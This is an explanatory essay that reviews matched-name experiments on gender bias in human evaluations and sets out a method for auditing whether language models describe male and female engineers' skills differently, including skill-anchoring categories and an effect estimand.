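# Matched-name audits of how language models describe engineers

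## How matched-name experiments on people work and what they found

A matched-name audit is a test of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An auditor gives the model a list of facts about an engineer and asks for a description of the person, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, keeping everything else the same. The auditor then checks whether the two descriptions list the same skills, in the same order, and explain them in the same way. No published study appears to have run exactly this test on engineers, so most of the evidence comes from similar tests, such as those of the recommendation letters and résumé summaries that models write. Social psychologists have used the same design on human judges since the 1960s, and their results conflict so sharply that an auditor who knows only the most famous experiment will start with the wrong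 expectations.

### Fixed material, random names

In a matched-name experiment, people judge identical material that carries a man's name for some of them and a woman's name for others. Psychologists also call this the Goldberg paradigm, after Philip Goldberg, who published an early and influential example in 1968. The material can be an article, a CV, a job application or a performance review. The researcher fixes its wording in advance and randomly assigns which name each judge sees. The judges, who are usually given a cover story that doesn't mention gender, answer questions on numbered scales about how competent the person is, how likely they would be to hire the person, and what salary they would offer. The researcher then compares the average answers for each name.

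Because the copies are assigned at random, the gap can be read as an effect of the name. Some judges mark more harshly than others. If judges picked their own copies, or if all the chemists got the man's name and all the physicists the woman's, those differences between judges could produce a gap. Random assignment spreads harsh and generous judges evenly over both names, apart from chance differences, and a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap of the observed size. If chance is a poor explanation, the name is the remaining one, because nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. Researchers can't draw this conclusion from records of real hiring, because the men and women who apply differ in experience, in field and in which posts they apply for. Strictly, the experiment measures the effect of the name, which can suggest ethnicity, age or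 class as well as gender.

Many of these designs show each judge only one version, because a professor who received two CVs identical except for the names John and Jennifer would immediately guess the purpose. Since no judge evaluates both people, any bias appears only as a difference between the judges who saw John's name and those who saw Jennifer's.

To say how large a gap is, researchers commonly use Cohen's d. It divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around their average:

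d = (average under the man's name − average under the woman's name) ÷ standard deviation

Dividing by the scatter makes a salary in dollars comparable with a rating on a seven-point scale. A positive d here indicates an advantage for the man, and a negative d indicates an advantage for the woman. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means a rating drawn at random from the favoured group is higher than one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For a d of 0.8, the figure is about 71 per cent.

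What the judges rate also matters. Psychologists sort the traits in gender stereotypes into agentic ones, which concern drive, mastery and leadership, and communal ones, which concern warmth, help and cooperation. *How Gender and Race Stereotypes Impact the Advancement of Scholars in STEM* (Eaton, Saunders and colleagues, 2020) summarises the research behind this division (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). People tend to consider being "intelligent" and "competent" typical of men, and being caring and unselfish typical of women. The same stereotype can therefore raise a woman's ratings for warmth and lower her ratings for ability, and a single overall score could hide both effects.

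### Joan McKay and the negligible average

Goldberg, in *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?* (1968), tested whether women undervalue professional work when they think another woman did it. He had 100 college women rate how strongly they associated each of 50 occupations with men or with women. They associated law and city planning with men, elementary-school teaching and dietetics with women, and linguistics and art history with neither in particular. Goldberg took one professional article from each of these six fields, cut each to about 1,500 words, and put them in two sets of booklets. An article credited to "John T. McKay" in one set was credited to "Joan T. McKay" in the other, and every booklet held three articles under men's names and three under women's. Forty other college women each read one booklet and answered nine questions after each article, on a scale from 1 (highly favourable)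 to 5 (highly unfavourable).

Six articles with nine questions each gave 54 comparisons between John and Joan. John was rated better in 44 and Joan in seven, with three ties. In law, the nine answers totaled 21.20 for John and 25.60 for Joan. Lower totals are better, so John led by about half a point per question. The gaps in city planning and linguistics were also statistically significant. Goldberg had expected the preference for John to reverse, or at least shrink considerably, in the women's fields. John still led in teaching and dietetics, though by margins small enough to be chance. Joan led by a quarter of a point in art history, although Goldberg's caption puts men ahead in every field.

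The count of 44 out of 54 is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons are not independent. The same forty women produced all of them, and a reader who disliked Joan's law article would probably mark it down on several of the nine questions. The 54 comparisons are closer to six pieces of evidence, one per article, each based on about twenty readers per name.

Many researchers repeated the experiment over the next two decades. *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989), by Janet Swim and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of that work, which statistically pools the effect sizes from many experiments. The average difference between ratings of men and of women was negligible, even when the researchers accounted for the judges' sex and the year of publication. But the effect sizes varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. An average near zero can therefore hide real effects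 that go in different directions under different conditions. It does rule out the simple reading of Goldberg, that people everywhere mark down any work with a woman's name on it. Swim and colleagues noted that other writers still often cited the 1968 experiment as if it had established this.

### John and Jennifer apply to run a laboratory

In the best-known modern version, *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues sent an application for a laboratory manager job to biology, chemistry and physics professors at six American research universities. The applicant was a recent science student who planned to go to graduate school, named John for 63 professors and Jennifer for 64. Earlier testing had found the two names equally likeable and recognisable. The professors believed that the student was real and would receive their ratings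 as career feedback, and none reported suspecting otherwise in the debriefing.

The researchers deliberately made the record ambiguous, because a flawless or hopeless one would leave judges little room to differ. The student had two years of research experience and had co-authored a publication, which made the application good but not outstanding.

| Outcome | John | Jennifer | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
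| Competence (1 to 7) | 4.01 / 4.10 | 3.33 / 3.32 | 0.71 |
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 3.74 / 3.92 | 2.96 / 2.84 | 0.75 |
| Willingness to mentor (1 to 7) | 4.74 / 4.73 | 4.00 / 3.91 | 0.67 |
| Starting salary | $30,521 / $29,333 | $27,111 / $25,000 | 0.60 |

Each cell of the table lists the average from male professors, then the average from female professors. The two hardly differ, so female professors preferred John about as much as male professors did. Across all professors, the average salary offer was $30,238 for John and $26,508 for Jennifer.

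Yet the professors liked Jennifer more, giving her an average of 4.35 on a separate seven-point scale, compared with 3.91 for John. The ratings therefore match both parts of the stereotype, with more warmth for the woman and less credit for ability. Moss-Racusin and colleagues also tested whether rated competence explained the name's effect on hireability. The name alone predicted hireability with a standardised coefficient of −0.35, which shrank to −0.10 and was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for rated competence. They concluded that the professors were less willing to hire Jennifer because they thought her less competent. The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it, since each professor rated competence and hireability in one sitting and a general impression could have influenced both.

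With 63 and 64 judges, the standard error of d is about 0.18, so a 95 per cent interval around the competence effect runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.07. An experiment of this size can reach significance only if the observed d is above about 0.35, so any significant result would exaggerate a small true effect.

### The replication and the quarrel over it

*Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, by a team including the social psychologists Nathan Honeycutt and Lee Jussim, reports a later registered replication of the experiment, in which the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. It consists of one direct replication, two direct replications with extensions, and a meta-analysis of the results. The team used the original methods and materials but drew on a wider range of universities and added faculty from technology, engineering and mathematics to the natural scientists.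 The 2012 result did not recur. The differences consistently favoured the woman, though they were smaller than those that had favoured the man in the original experiment.

*More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* (2025), a survey of the field in Jussim's newsletter Unsafe Science, reports that the three experiments had over 1,100 judges in all. That is more than eight times the original number and would reduce the standard error of a pooled d to about 0.06. The replication deserves far more weight than the original on the narrow question of how American science faculty rate this application.

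Jussim also criticises the 2012 paper directly in *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing*, published on Unsafe Science. He credits it with using actual faculty as judges but disputes much of the rest. Moss-Racusin and colleagues had called their sample representative because its make-up matched national averages for sex and race. Jussim answers that only faculty in 23 departments at six universities could have been selected, so the sample represented only those departments. Moss-Racusin and colleagues also defended the sample's modest size as a guard against false positives. Jussim is right that this reasoning is backwards, because small samples are notorious for false positives. By the usual calculation for two groups, a study needs about 128 judges to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.5, and nearly 800 to have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.2. The study's 127 professors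 were therefore just about enough to find a medium effect but far too few to find a small one.

The plan for the replication went first to the journal *Nature* in 2019, before any data had been collected, and *Nature* rejected it. Jussim has since published parts of the reviews, with replies, in Unsafe Science. One reviewer objected that John and Jennifer are ethnically specific names, so the experiment could at best measure bias about white women. Another pointed out that with only one pair of names, a quirk of that pair, such as how common each name is, might produce the whole result. Jussim replied that a replication with other names would no longer be a close replication, and that if using a single pair is such a weakness, nobody should have cited the original so widely either. The objection about names is sound, but it applies equally to the 2012 experiment and the replication.

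The replication cannot establish what professors' attitudes were in 2012. The original result may have been a fluke or a large overestimate, or faculty attitudes may have changed since then. Some of the later judges may also have heard of the John and Jennifer study, which had become famous.

### Professors, veterinary managers and engineering résumés

Other experiments changed the post, the judges or the strength of the record. Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci, psychologists at Cornell University, studied the hiring of tenure-track professors, junior academics in line for permanent posts. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* (Ceci and Williams, 2015) describes that work and a sequel. In the main experiment, 873 faculty in economics, psychology, biology and engineering ranked three finalists for an assistant professorship. The finalists were called "Dr. X", "Dr. Y" and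 "Dr. Z" instead of being given names, so the design is similar to a matched-name experiment but not identical. Imaginary colleagues had scored Dr. X and Dr. Z at 9.5 out of 10 and Dr. Y, a decoy, at 9.3.

Faculty preferred the woman to the equally qualified man by about two to one. Men and women in all four fields, including engineering, shared this preference, except for male economists, who had no preference. Because these judges saw a man and a woman together, Williams and Ceci had to hide the study's purpose. They described one finalist as "kind, socially-skilled, creative" and the other as "analytical, competitive, powerhouse", and alternated which sex got which description, so that the study appeared to compare personalities. They also ran a version in which each judge scored only one finalist, and the woman again scored higher. This partly answers the suspicion that faculty picked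 the woman merely to look fair when comparing her directly with a man.

A follow-up study tested whether the preference for women held when candidates were not equally strong. In it, 158 faculty ranked two men rated 9.5 and a woman rated 9.3, and 94 ranked two women rated 9.5 and a man rated 9.3. Both groups preferred the stronger candidates. The advantage for women thus seemed to apply only when candidates were equally strong. About 36 per cent of the 694 faculty approached gave complete answers, and they may differ from those who did not.

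Eaton and colleagues asked 251 physics and biology professors at eight large public universities to rate a CV for a postdoctoral position. The CV was the same within each field except for the name, which was one of eight suggesting a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Latino or white. Physicists rated the men as more competent and more hireable than the women, while biologists showed no such preference. Professors in both fields found the women more likeable, which matches the pattern for Jennifer in 2012. Physicists gave Black women and Latinas the lowest competence ratings. Comparisons between individual names rest on few people, an average of about sixteen professors per name in each field.

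Veterinary medicine offers a test of whether gender bias disappears when more women enter a profession. Women made up 5 per cent of British vets in 1960 and more than half by 2017. Begeny, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists*, showed 254 people with managerial experience in the profession a performance review that mixed praise with criticism. The review named the vet "Mark" for 122 of them and "Elizabeth" for 132. The managers judged Mark more competent and recommended a salary $3,475 higher than Elizabeth's, a gap of 8 per cent.

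Afterwards the researchers asked the managers whether discrimination against women was still a problem in the profession. The preference for Mark came mainly from the 44.5 per cent who thought it was not. The manager's gender made no detectable difference. Begeny and colleagues treat the belief that bias is over as a warning sign for bias, and it may be a good one. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, and managers who hold it may differ from the others in ways that explain the preference. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about the name but only a correlation for the belief.

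Few experiments cover engineers themselves. The closest in subject is a master's thesis, *Evaluating the Implications of Sex and Gender of Applicants on Job Placement* (Warden, 2015), in which 96 psychology students at the University of Idaho played a personnel officer at an engineering firm. Each student read four résumés and placed the applicants in four engineering jobs, which ranged from wholly independent to wholly collaborative work. Two applicants had men's names and two had women's. Within each pair, one résumé listed masculine pastimes and volunteering, such as football, rugby or firefighting, and the other listed feminine ones, such as ballet, yoga or work at a women's shelter.

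The applicant's sex had no overall effect on ratings of qualification, competence or likability, or on job placement. Suggested salaries could range from $50,000 to $90,000, and the averages for men and women differed by about $750, which was well within chance. Students rated applicants with masculine pastimes as more competent (5.98 for the man and 5.87 for the woman) than those with feminine pastimes (5.69 and 5.63), but as less likable. The woman with masculine pastimes was the least liked of the four, at 5.13 out of 7.

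This thesis is weak evidence about the effect of a name. Warden used four different résumés of equivalent quality instead of one fixed text, so the wording varied slightly along with the names. Ratings were also near 6 out of 7, which left little room for higher scores. The thesis does suggest that a line about rugby or ballet can change a reader's view of an engineer more than "Adam" or "Sara" does, which is a reason to watch the details in a description as well as the name.

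### What might reconcile the results

The best-supported explanation is the strength of the applicant's record, since judges who have clear evidence of ability rely less on stereotypes. Ceci and Williams draw on a meta-analysis of simulated employment decisions by Amanda Koch and colleagues. In male-dominated jobs, the preference for men had a d of 0.29 when applicants were average or ambiguous, 0.02 when they were clearly competent, and 0.01 when the judges had a motive to be careful. A 1999 experiment by Rhea Steinpreis and colleagues also fits this explanation. Its 238 psychology professors favoured the man when the CV was a junior applicant's, but had no preference when it was an accomplished senior applicant's. On this account, the stereotype hurt Jennifer because her record was middling, but did not affect the finalists, who were rated 9.5 out of 10.

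The account can explain why a preference for men vanishes, but not a two-to-one preference for women. The replication is also a problem for it, because judges read the same middling file as in 2012 and leaned toward women instead of men.

The type of job may also affect the result. When the Williams and Ceci experiment appeared, Slate Star Codex's *Trouble Walking Down The Hallway* (2015) praised the pair for a supplement that acknowledged the conflict with earlier work and proposed reasons for it. The first was the difference between a laboratory manager and a tenure-track professor. Universities have campaigned for decades to appoint more women as professors, and Ceci and Williams think faculty have come to value diversity themselves. It is less clear that such a campaign would affect hiring for a junior technical job or a vet's annual review.

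The date of an experiment may also matter. Stewart-Williams, in *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, describes a recent preprint in which American STEM professors rated research records more highly under women's names than under men's, and were more willing to recommend the women for promotion or tenure. Stewart-Williams suspects that efforts to correct an old bias have overshot. But timing alone does not explain the results, because the experiments on physicists and on veterinary managers both date from 2020, several years after the two-to-one result, and both favoured the man. The share of women in a field does not fully explain them either. Biologists had no preference and physicists preferred men, as one would expect if bias lingers where women are few, but engineering faculty preferred the woman, and veterinary managers preferred the man even though most of their profession are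 women.

The findings differ partly because the experiments used different kinds of rating. In two of the experiments where judges rated men as more competent, they also rated women as more likeable, so a researcher who had asked only about likeability would have reported a bias in favour of women. Ratings are also hard to compare because a judge may hold a woman to a different standard from a man and still circle the same number, which psychologists call shifting standards.

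Each side has a reply to the other's best evidence. Those who find bias against women say that outstanding records are the exception. Moss-Racusin and colleagues argue that most aspiring scientists are like the applicant in their experiment, promising but unproven, and that such people depend most on a professor's encouragement. Someone who loses a little of it early may never reach the shortlist on which women do well. The other side points to the number and size of the studies. In his 2025 survey, Jussim counted three experiments on faculty hiring that favoured men, with 616 participants in total, and seven that favoured women, with nearly 15,000. *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a review by Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Williams, who set out to work through their disagreements together, also concluded that women are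 more likely than men to be hired for tenure-track posts. *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (2026) argues that the larger and stronger studies are cited less, which leaves many faculty with a false picture.

Jussim's headcount overstates the case somewhat. A single study, with 9,054 participants, supplies three-fifths of the larger total, and participants from studies with different designs can't simply be added together. The effects are also modest where the survey gives them in comparable units. In one German experiment with 1,818 professors, women had an advantage of 0.19 standard deviations for an invitation to interview and 0.13 for perceived qualification. Still, the recent evidence on faculty hiring points fairly clearly to an advantage for women, which most people would not guess from the 2012 paper.

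Outside universities, the best evidence comes from field audits, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. Unsafe Science's *No Evidence for Workplace Sex Discrimination* bases the claim in its title on its interpretation of a 2023 meta-analysis by Michael Schaerer and colleagues. The meta-analysis covered 85 field audits from 1976 to 2020, with more than 360,000 applications. An average across many occupations can still hide opposite effects in individual occupations, as it did in the Goldberg replications.

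For engineering, the human evidence consists of faculty experiments that tend to favour women and a student experiment that found no difference. This is not a firm basis for predicting which gender a description of an engineer would favour, so an audit needs a test that can detect a gap in either direction.

### When the judge also writes the text

The same design can be applied to language models as a name-swap audit, in which the auditor changes only the name in the input and compares the outputs. In a decision audit, the model returns a score, a ranking or a choice between candidates. The model takes the place of the student in Goldberg's experiment, so the auditor can compare averages and compute d exactly as before. In a description audit, the model writes a text about the person. The auditor holds the facts about the engineer fixed and compares the texts, whereas in Goldberg's experiment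 the article was the fixed input and the ratings varied.

That reversal makes the outcome much richer and much harder to measure. A professor rating competence circles a number, but researchers studying a paragraph about an engineer have to decide what to count, such as which skills appear, which one comes first, and whether the text attributes a success to talent or to hard work. They have to decide this before looking at the results, because otherwise some difference will always turn up. Agentic and communal traits, which were questions on the researcher's form in the human experiments, are now words that the model includes or omits.

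Human judges differ from one another, and random assignment accounts for that. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same request under the same name yields a different text each time, and the auditor has to collect many texts under each name to learn how much they vary anyway. Unlike a person, the model can describe John in one conversation and Jennifer in another with no memory of the first, so the same judge can handle both versions without guessing the purpose from the comparison. But 127 texts from one model are answers from a single respondent rather than from 127 professors, so they support conclusions only about that model under that request.

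The two kinds of audit can also give different results. A model might give two engineers the same score out of ten but, when asked to describe them, open with circuit design for one and with patience towards junior colleagues for the other. A decision audit would record no difference. A model might also write near-identical descriptions and give unequal scores. A model filling in a rating form has to answer every question, whereas one writing freely can leave circuit design out of one description altogether. An auditor will notice the omission only by comparing the text with the original facts.

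## Defining what it means to anchor an engineer's skills differently

Skill anchoring means what a description ties a skill to, including its place in the text, its cause, its evidence and its purpose. It is unrelated to the anchoring effect in judgement research, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. The question "Does the model anchor an engineer's skills differently for men and women?" is too vague to test, because almost any two texts differ somewhere and an auditor can always call the difference anchoring. To test for it, an auditor has to break the definition into separate claims that the texts could contradict.

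### One engineer, two true descriptions

Take an invented source profile, meaning the fixed set of facts that the model receives about the engineer:

- Eight years as a mechanical engineer at a pump manufacturer.
- Redesigned the housing of an industrial pump and cut its vibration by 30 per cent.
- Traced the vibration to the old housing with finite element analysis, a computer method for calculating how a part deforms under load.
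- Put the new housing through eleven rounds of tests. A senior colleague checked the drawings.
- The redesigned pump can run at a higher speed and needs fewer repair visits from the maintenance team.
- Trains new graduates on the test rig and wrote the guide they use.

A model might write this about Peter:

> Peter is a mechanical engineer whose finite element analysis traced a vibration problem to the housing of an industrial pump. He redesigned the housing and cut the vibration by 30 per cent, so the pump can now run at a higher speed. He also trains new graduates.

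And it might write this about Helen:

> Helen is a mechanical engineer who trains new graduates on the test rig and wrote the guide they use. After eleven rounds of tests, and with a senior colleague checking the drawings, she helped cut the vibration of an industrial pump by 30 per cent, which saves the maintenance team repair visits.

Both texts are positive, and the profile supports every statement in them. But Peter comes across as someone who solved an engineering problem, while Helen comes across as a good colleague who was present when it was solved.

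A check for positive or negative tone would miss this. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) give a similar example with two biographies. A program that scores tone labelled both "positive", and a search for typical agentic and communal words found none in either, although one person plainly came across as more in charge.

A single pair of texts proves nothing about a model, of course, since on the next request Peter might get Helen's paragraph.

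### Six things a description can do with the same facts

The two paragraphs differ in six ways that an auditor could record separately.

| What the text does | Peter | Helen | What an auditor could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a skill | Includes the analysis, omits the guide | Includes the guide, omits the analysis | Whether each fact in the profile appears |
| Puts it first | Analysis | Training graduates | Which skill comes first |
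| Elaborates it | Five words on training | Fourteen words on training | Words or concrete details per skill |
| Explains it | His own analysis | Persistence and a colleague's check | Talent, effort, help from others, or no cause |
| Hedges it | "cut" | "helped to cut" | Wording that weakens the claim |
| Gives it a purpose | A faster pump | Fewer repair visits for colleagues | A technical result, a service to people, or none |

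The six forms are a working scheme, and they have not been validated as psychologists validate a questionnaire, by checking that different raters agree and that its parts measure different things. The forms also overlap. For example, the clause about the senior colleague both adds detail to the story and divides the credit for it, so an auditor needs to write a rule, before seeing any output, for where to count it. Some forms matter more than others. Omitting a skill is more serious than moving the analysis to the last sentence, where a patient reader will still find it.

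Each row gives a hypothesis that can fail. For order, the hypothesis might be that descriptions of this engineer open with a technical skill more often under one gender's names than under the other's. It should not name a direction, since the matched-name experiments on people have found differences in both directions. The auditor also needs to decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter, for example anything under five percentage points. Without that threshold, no result could refute the hypothesis, because no experiment can show that a gap is exactly zero.

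The six forms may still miss some differences. *Gender bias and performance feedback* (Burd, Bremner and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of workplace reviews run for the Behavioural Insights Team. One of its outcomes, how well the language of a review predicts the gender of its subject, would catch the differences that the six forms miss. An auditor can apply this measure by deleting names and pronouns from the descriptions and testing whether a reader or a program guesses the gender better than chance. Success would show that the texts differ but not how, and the difference might be as trivial as a preference for "skilled" over "adept".

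### Shifting standards, or why the same praise may not be equal

If a model calls both Peter and Helen "a very good engineer", the phrase may still describe different levels of skill, which a tally of compliments would miss. Biernat and Manis (1994), in *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments*, argue that people judge someone against what they expect of that person's group, so "very good" can mean "very good for a woman". Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* gives the example that people may call a woman more aggressive than a comparable man because they expected less aggression from her.

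Researchers can detect a shifting standard by asking for the same judgement on two scales, one using words such as "good", whose meaning changes with the group being judged, and one using units such as dollars or test scores, which mean the same for everybody. In 1991 Biernat, Manis and Thomas Nelson asked people to judge the financial success of men and women in short profiles. People rated the men as more successful when they answered in dollars, but not when they answered in words. Biernat and Manis then found the same pattern across four studies, using stereotypes about competence, verbal ability and athletic ability. In *Race‐based shifting standards of SES*, Weeks, Robinson and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect for judgements of people's social class by race.

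Biernat, M.J. Tocci and Joan Williams compared partners' written comments about junior lawyers with the numerical ratings the partners gave them. According to ABA Journal's *Study Finds Disconnect Between Numbers and Narratives in Associate Job Reviews*, the study covered 234 lawyers at a Wall Street firm. The written comments treated women as well as men or better, but men did better in the numerical ratings, which were the ones that counted for promotion. *Inconsistent evaluations may affect promotion of women in law firms* (2011), a release about the study, offers two explanations. The partners may have used kind words to soften a low score, or they may have expected less of women and praised them for exceeding those expectations. The researchers doubted the first explanation because the junior lawyers had no direct access to the reviews. The lawyers were different people doing different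 work, so the study could not hold performance fixed as a matched-name experiment does. It shows that the comparison between men and women at one firm can differ between written comments and ratings, but not which was closer to the truth.

Readers may shift standards too. *Decoding Subjective Evaluations* (Kobrynowicz and Biernat, 1997) reports three experiments on how people translate a vague compliment back into concrete behaviour. When told that someone was a very good parent, people tended to picture more hands-on care from a mother than from a father.

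Adjectives are therefore poor evidence of equal treatment in a description audit. "Cut vibration by 30 per cent" means the same thing under any name, and an auditor can check it against the profile. So the elaboration row of the table should count concrete facts separately from praise. If a model gave Helen more compliments and Peter more results, a total of positive words would put Helen ahead.

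### The same fact with two meanings

Stereotypes can also act earlier, when people interpret a fact. In *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993) ran two experiments in which people read something ambiguous about a person, such as that the person had hit someone annoying. Readers judged the act more aggressive when a construction worker did it than when a housewife did, apparently because they imagined the construction worker punching and the housewife smacking. When the text specified what had happened, the stereotype no longer affected their judgement.

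Ziva Kunda, Lisa Sinclair and Dale Griffin took this further in a 1997 paper, *Equal Ratings but Separate Meanings*. People rated lawyers and construction workers as about equally aggressive, but expected the lawyers to argue and the construction workers to get into fights.

"Led the pump redesign" is ambiguous. It can mean that the engineer made the technical decisions, or that the engineer kept four people organised and cheerful. A model that expands the phrase has to pick one meaning, and the engineer's name may influence which one. If so, the gap between names should be larger for vague facts than for specific ones. An auditor can test this by writing each fact both ways, with "led the redesign" in one profile and "chose the material and set the wall thickness" in another. If the gap is as large for the specific version, ambiguity is not the explanation.

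### Merit redefined, and a replication that went the other way

In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants judged applicants for police chief who had either street experience or formal education. They saw the applicants' qualities much the same whether the applicant was a man or a woman, but tended to rate a quality as more important to the job when the man had it. Participants who thought themselves especially objective did this more. If models did something similar, it would appear in which skills a description includes and which it puts first, since an opening sentence implies what matters in an engineer.

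The finding did not replicate. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiments with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan, and Uhlmann himself was on the team. Candidate gender had no overall effect on the criteria people set. Male evaluators slightly preferred the woman (d = −0.128, where negative values favour the woman), and female evaluators had no consistent preference (d = 0.018). People who saw themselves as objective tended to set criteria that favoured women, the opposite of the original result. Of 194 researchers who forecast the outcome, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against the woman.

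One result did fit the old theory. Male evaluators whose self-image the researchers had just threatened became less favourable to the woman, though they still did not prefer the man. Tierney and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the reversal is that some participants knew this kind of study and did not want to look sexist, since those who had taken part in similar research tended to favour women. They call their attempt to combine the two findings highly speculative.

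Redefined merit is therefore worth testing for, though there is no strong reason to expect it. The test requires more than one profile. If a model opens with Peter's finite element analysis, it may be following the stereotype that men are technical, or it may be promoting whatever Peter is best at. A second profile, of an engineer who is outstanding with clients and ordinary at analysis, can distinguish the two explanations. If the model is following the stereotype, it should still open with technical skill when the name is male, but if it is redefining merit, it should open with the client work.

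### What managers write about technology workers

*Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) is the closest human counterpart to a description audit. Correll and colleagues coded managers' written reviews at a Fortune 500 technology company for 88 attributes of language and compared them with the managers' numerical ratings. They distinguish "viewing", what managers notice and write down, from "valuing", how strongly a given remark is associated with a high rating.

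Managers were equally likely to describe men and women as having technical ability, the attribute that matters most for engineers. But they viewed women as too aggressive and men as too soft. They also valued "taking charge" differently by gender, as it was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women.

*The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* (Nittle, 2021), an account for Stanford's business school, adds details that correspond to several rows of the table. Managers more often saw women as helpful and considerate, but these traits did not earn anyone top ratings. Being a "visionary" did not raise a woman's rating. A note that someone should improve their technical skills hurt women but not men. Critical feedback to men tended to name a next step, such as joining a particular team, while feedback to women was vaguer. Having a senior advocate improved women's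 chances of a top rating but not men's.

These results are more useful for forming hypotheses than for proving them. The men and women in the reviews were different people, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in what they did. With 88 attributes, about four would also pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance even if gender made no difference.

*Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, a later study by Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, conflicts with the earlier finding on valuing. In performance reviews that expert linguists had annotated for agentic and communal language, agentic language benefited women more than men, especially women who outperformed. One study measured a specific behaviour and the other a whole style of writing, which may be enough to explain the conflict. Still, an auditor can't assume that giving Helen more words like "drove" and "led"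 would help her more or less than it would help Peter.

The two stages are easier to separate in a language model than in a manager. A description audit measures viewing. To measure valuing, the auditor can give the model the same prewritten sentence, such as "took charge of the redesign", under each name and ask for a rating. Correll and colleagues could not randomly assign the same sentence to two employees.

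In *Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time*, a University of Kansas thesis, Watkins (2022) had participants rate an applicant's engineering competence after a résumé, an interview and a writing sample. Participants learned the applicant's gender only at the interview, which went very well, averagely or badly. This study and a companion study on race, with 661 participants in all, found little sign of bias in hiring decisions. Among White participants, however, the average-performing man did better than the average-performing woman. This result is consistent with the idea that people rely on stereotypes when an applicant's record is middling, but chance often produces a difference in one subgroup when the full sample has none.

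The purpose row needs a separate justification, because helping the maintenance team is not obviously worse than making a faster pump. In *Nuts and Bolts and People* (2007), the sociologist Wendy Faulkner drew on observation of engineers whose jobs mixed calculation with negotiation and coordination. Many of them nevertheless treated the technical part as the real engineering. If that attitude is common, a text that ties Helen's redesign to her colleagues' convenience associates her with the less prestigious side of the profession, even if its tone is warm. Fieldwork of this kind can show that engineers draw the distinction, but not how many do. And a hiring manager who is short of people who can talk to technicians might well prefer Helen's paragraph.

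### The quantity to estimate

An attribute is one skill or trait that a description credits to the engineer, such as finite element analysis or patience. For each attribute the auditor chooses a form from the table and records a number, for instance 1 if the text opens with the analysis and 0 if it doesn't. Call this number Y. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the thing to compare is the expected value of Y, written E(Y), which is the average it would settle at over endlessly many runs. For attribute k, the quantity to estimate is:

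Δk = average over profiles of [E(Yk under male names) − E(Yk under female names)]

The auditor takes one profile, generates many descriptions of it under several male and several female names, and subtracts the average for the female names from the average for the male names. The auditor repeats this for every other profile and averages the differences. Because the subtraction happens within each profile, the auditor compares a pump specialist only with the same pump specialist under other names.

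A positive Δ means that descriptions under male names contain more of the measured feature, which is not always an advantage. For hedging, it would mean that the men's achievements are described with weaker verbs.

Suppose an audit uses three profiles, and the share of descriptions that open with a technical skill is 20 percentage points higher under male names for the first, 10 higher for the second and 6 lower for the third. Δ is then (20 + 10 − 6) ÷ 3 = 8 points. This average hides the reversal in the third profile, so the separate gaps belong in the results too. Δ also depends on which profiles the auditor wrote. Adding three more like the third would have cut it to 1 point.

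Δ alone can't tell whether the model promotes Peter or demotes Helen. A version of the profile with no name helps here, because the gap splits exactly into two parts:

Δk = (male names − no name) + (no name − female names)

Suppose 62 per cent of descriptions open with a technical skill under male names, 50 per cent under female names and 60 per cent with no name. The gap between male and female names is 12 points. The male rate is 2 points above the no-name rate and the female rate is 10 points below it, so the female names account for most of the gap. If the no-name rate were 51 per cent, the male names would account for 11 of the 12 points.

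The no-name version may not be neutral. A model that gets no name may still write "he", which makes the baseline partly a male condition and its results similar to those for male names for that reason alone. Leaving out the name also changes the task a little, since a text about "the engineer" tends to be more formal than one about Helen. The comparison shows which group of names departs from the model's default, but that default can itself be skewed.

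The rows on explanation, hedging and purpose can mislead, because a text can only explain a skill that it mentions. Suppose that 90 of 100 descriptions of Peter mention the redesign, and 45 of them credit his own ability. For Helen, 60 of 100 mention it, and 30 credit her ability. Among the texts that mention the redesign, the share is 50 per cent for both, so the model appears to treat them equally. But across all the descriptions, 45 per cent of Peter's credit his ability and only 30 per cent of Helen's credit hers. Restricting the comparison to texts that mention the skill also undoes the benefit of holding everything but the name fixed, because the name has already influenced which texts qualify. A safer main measure counts every text and scores it 0 when the skill is missing. The restricted share is still worth reporting beside it, because it shows how the model describes the skill when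 it mentions it.

### When a difference is unwarranted

Some differences are clearly harmless, such as changes from "he" to "she" that only reflect grammar. Different standards can also be legitimate. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gives the example of judging second-graders' work by one standard and college students' by another. Similarly, a reader is right to expect less of an engineer who graduated last month.

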